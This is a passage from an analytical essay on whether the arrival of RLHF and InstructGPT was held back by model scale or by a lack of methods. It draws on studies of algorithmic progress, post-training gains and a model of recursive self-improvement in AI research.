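Getting customers was probably the hardest part to speed up. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user account, so the 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from at least 156 accounts. OpenAI had to wait for people to find uses for its early model, unless it settled for prompts written by contractors.

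Faster researchers might also have done better than the table suggests. They might have needed fewer experiments, because they could have studied each result more thoroughly. For example, they could have noticed the labelers' preference for copied text by reading a few hundred of the 2019 labels closely, before collecting tens of thousands more. GPT-3 might also have arrived earlier, since designing it and writing its training software took thought too. The 8 months are the most that waiting can explain in the actual history, and faster researchers might have shortened them.

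### When scale and ideas are complements

The lack of a strong model and the lack of methods can both explain the delay, because better models can make better methods more useful, and vice versa. Researchers may then know a method early but have little reason to refine it until stronger models make the effort worthwhile.

Suppose that refining a method takes a researcher 20 months. The result is worth as much as 5 months of other work with a weak model, and 50 months with a strong one. An ordinary team would sensibly wait for the strong model. A team that thinks ten times as fast could do the work in 2 months, so it would refine the method immediately.

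With a strict threshold, the fast team gets nothing from the weak model, and what the team learns there may not carry over. If the work is all thinking, the team starts in May 2020 and finishes in a little over 10 months, as before. If scale and ideas are complements, the team can do most of that thinking before GPT-3 arrives and have the method ready for it after 8 months. The team would also have a modest tool based on GPT-2 after about 2 months. The final assistant arrives only slightly sooner, so most of the extra benefit comes from narrow uses and from what the team learns.

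Christiano's comments under his post are consistent with this. He wrote that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that otherwise someone "would have got [it] done later when it mattered". He also said that John Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, GPT-3 both made the method more useful and attracted the people who could refine it.

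He thinks the most compelling argument against the impact of his early work is similar. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working later, so researchers could have spent the time on approaches better suited to small models and left these methods until someone developed them anyway. In a footnote, he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

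The critic who had challenged him about ChatGPT had a good objection. He said that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF pipeline, and many of the same people had founded or joined Anthropic. GPT-3 had been public for more than two years by then. If better models reliably drew researchers to the method, more labs should have been using it. The delay at other labs suggests that know-how and conviction still mattered after the models were strong enough.

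The size comparisons also fit poorly with a simple version of the view that scale and preference fine-tuning each make the other more valuable. In Anthropic's test with crowdworkers, preference fine-tuning raised small models' ratings about as much as large ones'. But the same gain in ratings is more useful in a model that is already nearly reliable, so the argument for this view is stronger when gains are measured by absolute benefit than by win rates.

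### How far algorithmic progress depends on compute

If better algorithms help only when developers have enough compute, researchers who think faster will often have to wait for hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether algorithmic gains in pretraining depend on compute in this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

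Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain, extended to vary with scale. If an old method uses C operations and a new method matches its performance with C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). An improvement is scale-independent if f is the same for every C.

The team first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and together they cut it by a factor of less than 10. The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale.

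Extrapolating this trend to a typical 2023 compute budget gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Developers also learned to train models on more text for their size, which multiplies the gain by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains why the distinction between scale-independent and scale-dependent progress matters for researchers who can't get more compute. New ideas add the same amount of capability at any compute budget if progress is scale-independent, but may add much more at a large budget if it is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important idea can look modest in small experiments, so a lack of compute can also delay its discovery.

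This may have happened with the 2017 prototype. It used an LSTM, a design that fell further behind the transformer as compute grew, so its poor results were weak evidence of how well human feedback would work on a transformer.

The most serious problem with the 88% figure is that it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10²² operations, about what the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took to train. A small error in the measured trend could therefore change the result a lot. The two changes still made up most of the total when the team varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, but more careful tuning of large LSTMs might narrow that difference further.

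*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides contrary evidence. It fitted statistical models to results from many published language models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little. Its data come from real models at large scale, but those models differ in many ways at once, which makes the effect of design harder to isolate than in the experiments, which were run only at small scale. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but it is much less certain that it grew to 352.

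These results concern pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues explicitly leave out instruction tuning and recent reinforcement learning. Training on human comparisons can make a model more helpful without making its pretraining more efficient. The study therefore supports the idea that some methods need scale, but doesn't show that RLHF is one of them.

### What cheap improvements after pretraining are worth

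Davidson and colleagues provide the strongest general evidence that ideas can substitute for scale. They estimated the compute-equivalent gains from improvements made after pretraining, using published results rather than new experiments. When a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, they used the ratio of the two models' compute as a lower bound on the gain.

Measured by labelers' preferences, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900-fold for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and preference fine-tuning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have (30 × 130 = 3,900). The gain was more than 130-fold on three benchmarks, including two for summarization, but there was no gain on many others.

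Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain, which most of the surveyed techniques exceeded, is equivalent to a little over a year of growth, and a 130-fold gain to about three and a half years. If these figures are taken literally, a team that worked out preference fine-tuning early could have avoided a very long wait for larger models.

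But we shouldn't take the 3,900 figure literally. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because the training aimed at exactly the preferences being measured. They also warn that gains look large on tasks where extra pretraining helps little, such as following instructions. We therefore can't use the figure to work out how much pretraining a model needs before tuning makes it useful.

Some of their other examples support the complements view. Asking a model to reason step by step usually helps large models more than small ones, and small models struggled to learn to use tools such as calculators. The techniques typically used less than 1% of pretraining compute, but a team with only a small model could have found some of them and reasonably concluded that they weren't very useful.

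### Faster research as a feedback loop

The value of faster thinking also matters for whether AI systems could speed up their own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop: better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating, without more researchers or compute, if

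(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past data that the first term is 1 and the third is 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

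Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 7 points would triple it again, which is just enough to sustain that pace without more people or hardware.

The authors estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity while its models gained 16 points, and 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At that rate, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.9, so progress would slow unless people or compute also increased.

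The most important number in this calculation, how much capability adds to research, is also the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on it, and they consider the engineers' fourfold estimate very likely too high. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, and they think the effect is increasing. So 9% is a reason to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining over that period, but not a good forecast.

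Their model also allows for bottlenecks like those that slowed the InstructGPT work, including human labor, data and compute for experiments. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Separately, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers' returns fell much more slowly. The test covered a single narrow task, but it is some evidence that the easy gains from more thinking on a fixed problem can run out quickly.

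Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to the claim that algorithmic progress must wait for compute. They contrast two simple formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T, or capability = min(A, T) × T.

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100 under either formula. Raising A further to 100 increases capability to 1,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second, because compute is now the limit. If the second formula is right, researchers who improve algorithms quickly will soon have to wait for better hardware.

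However, researchers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they expected to have a lot of compute. They had little reason to look for methods that worked best with little compute. A team limited to GPT-2 might have searched harder for ways to improve it, and some later results with small models suggest that many improvements were possible.

We can't tell from the history of RLHF whether it had to wait for scale or for ideas, because OpenAI changed its models and methods together. We also can't infer how often new methods have to wait for scale from one case, especially one that people study because it became important. A better test would be to follow many methods from the time researchers first tried them on small models, including those that later failed, and record which ones became useful only after the models grew.
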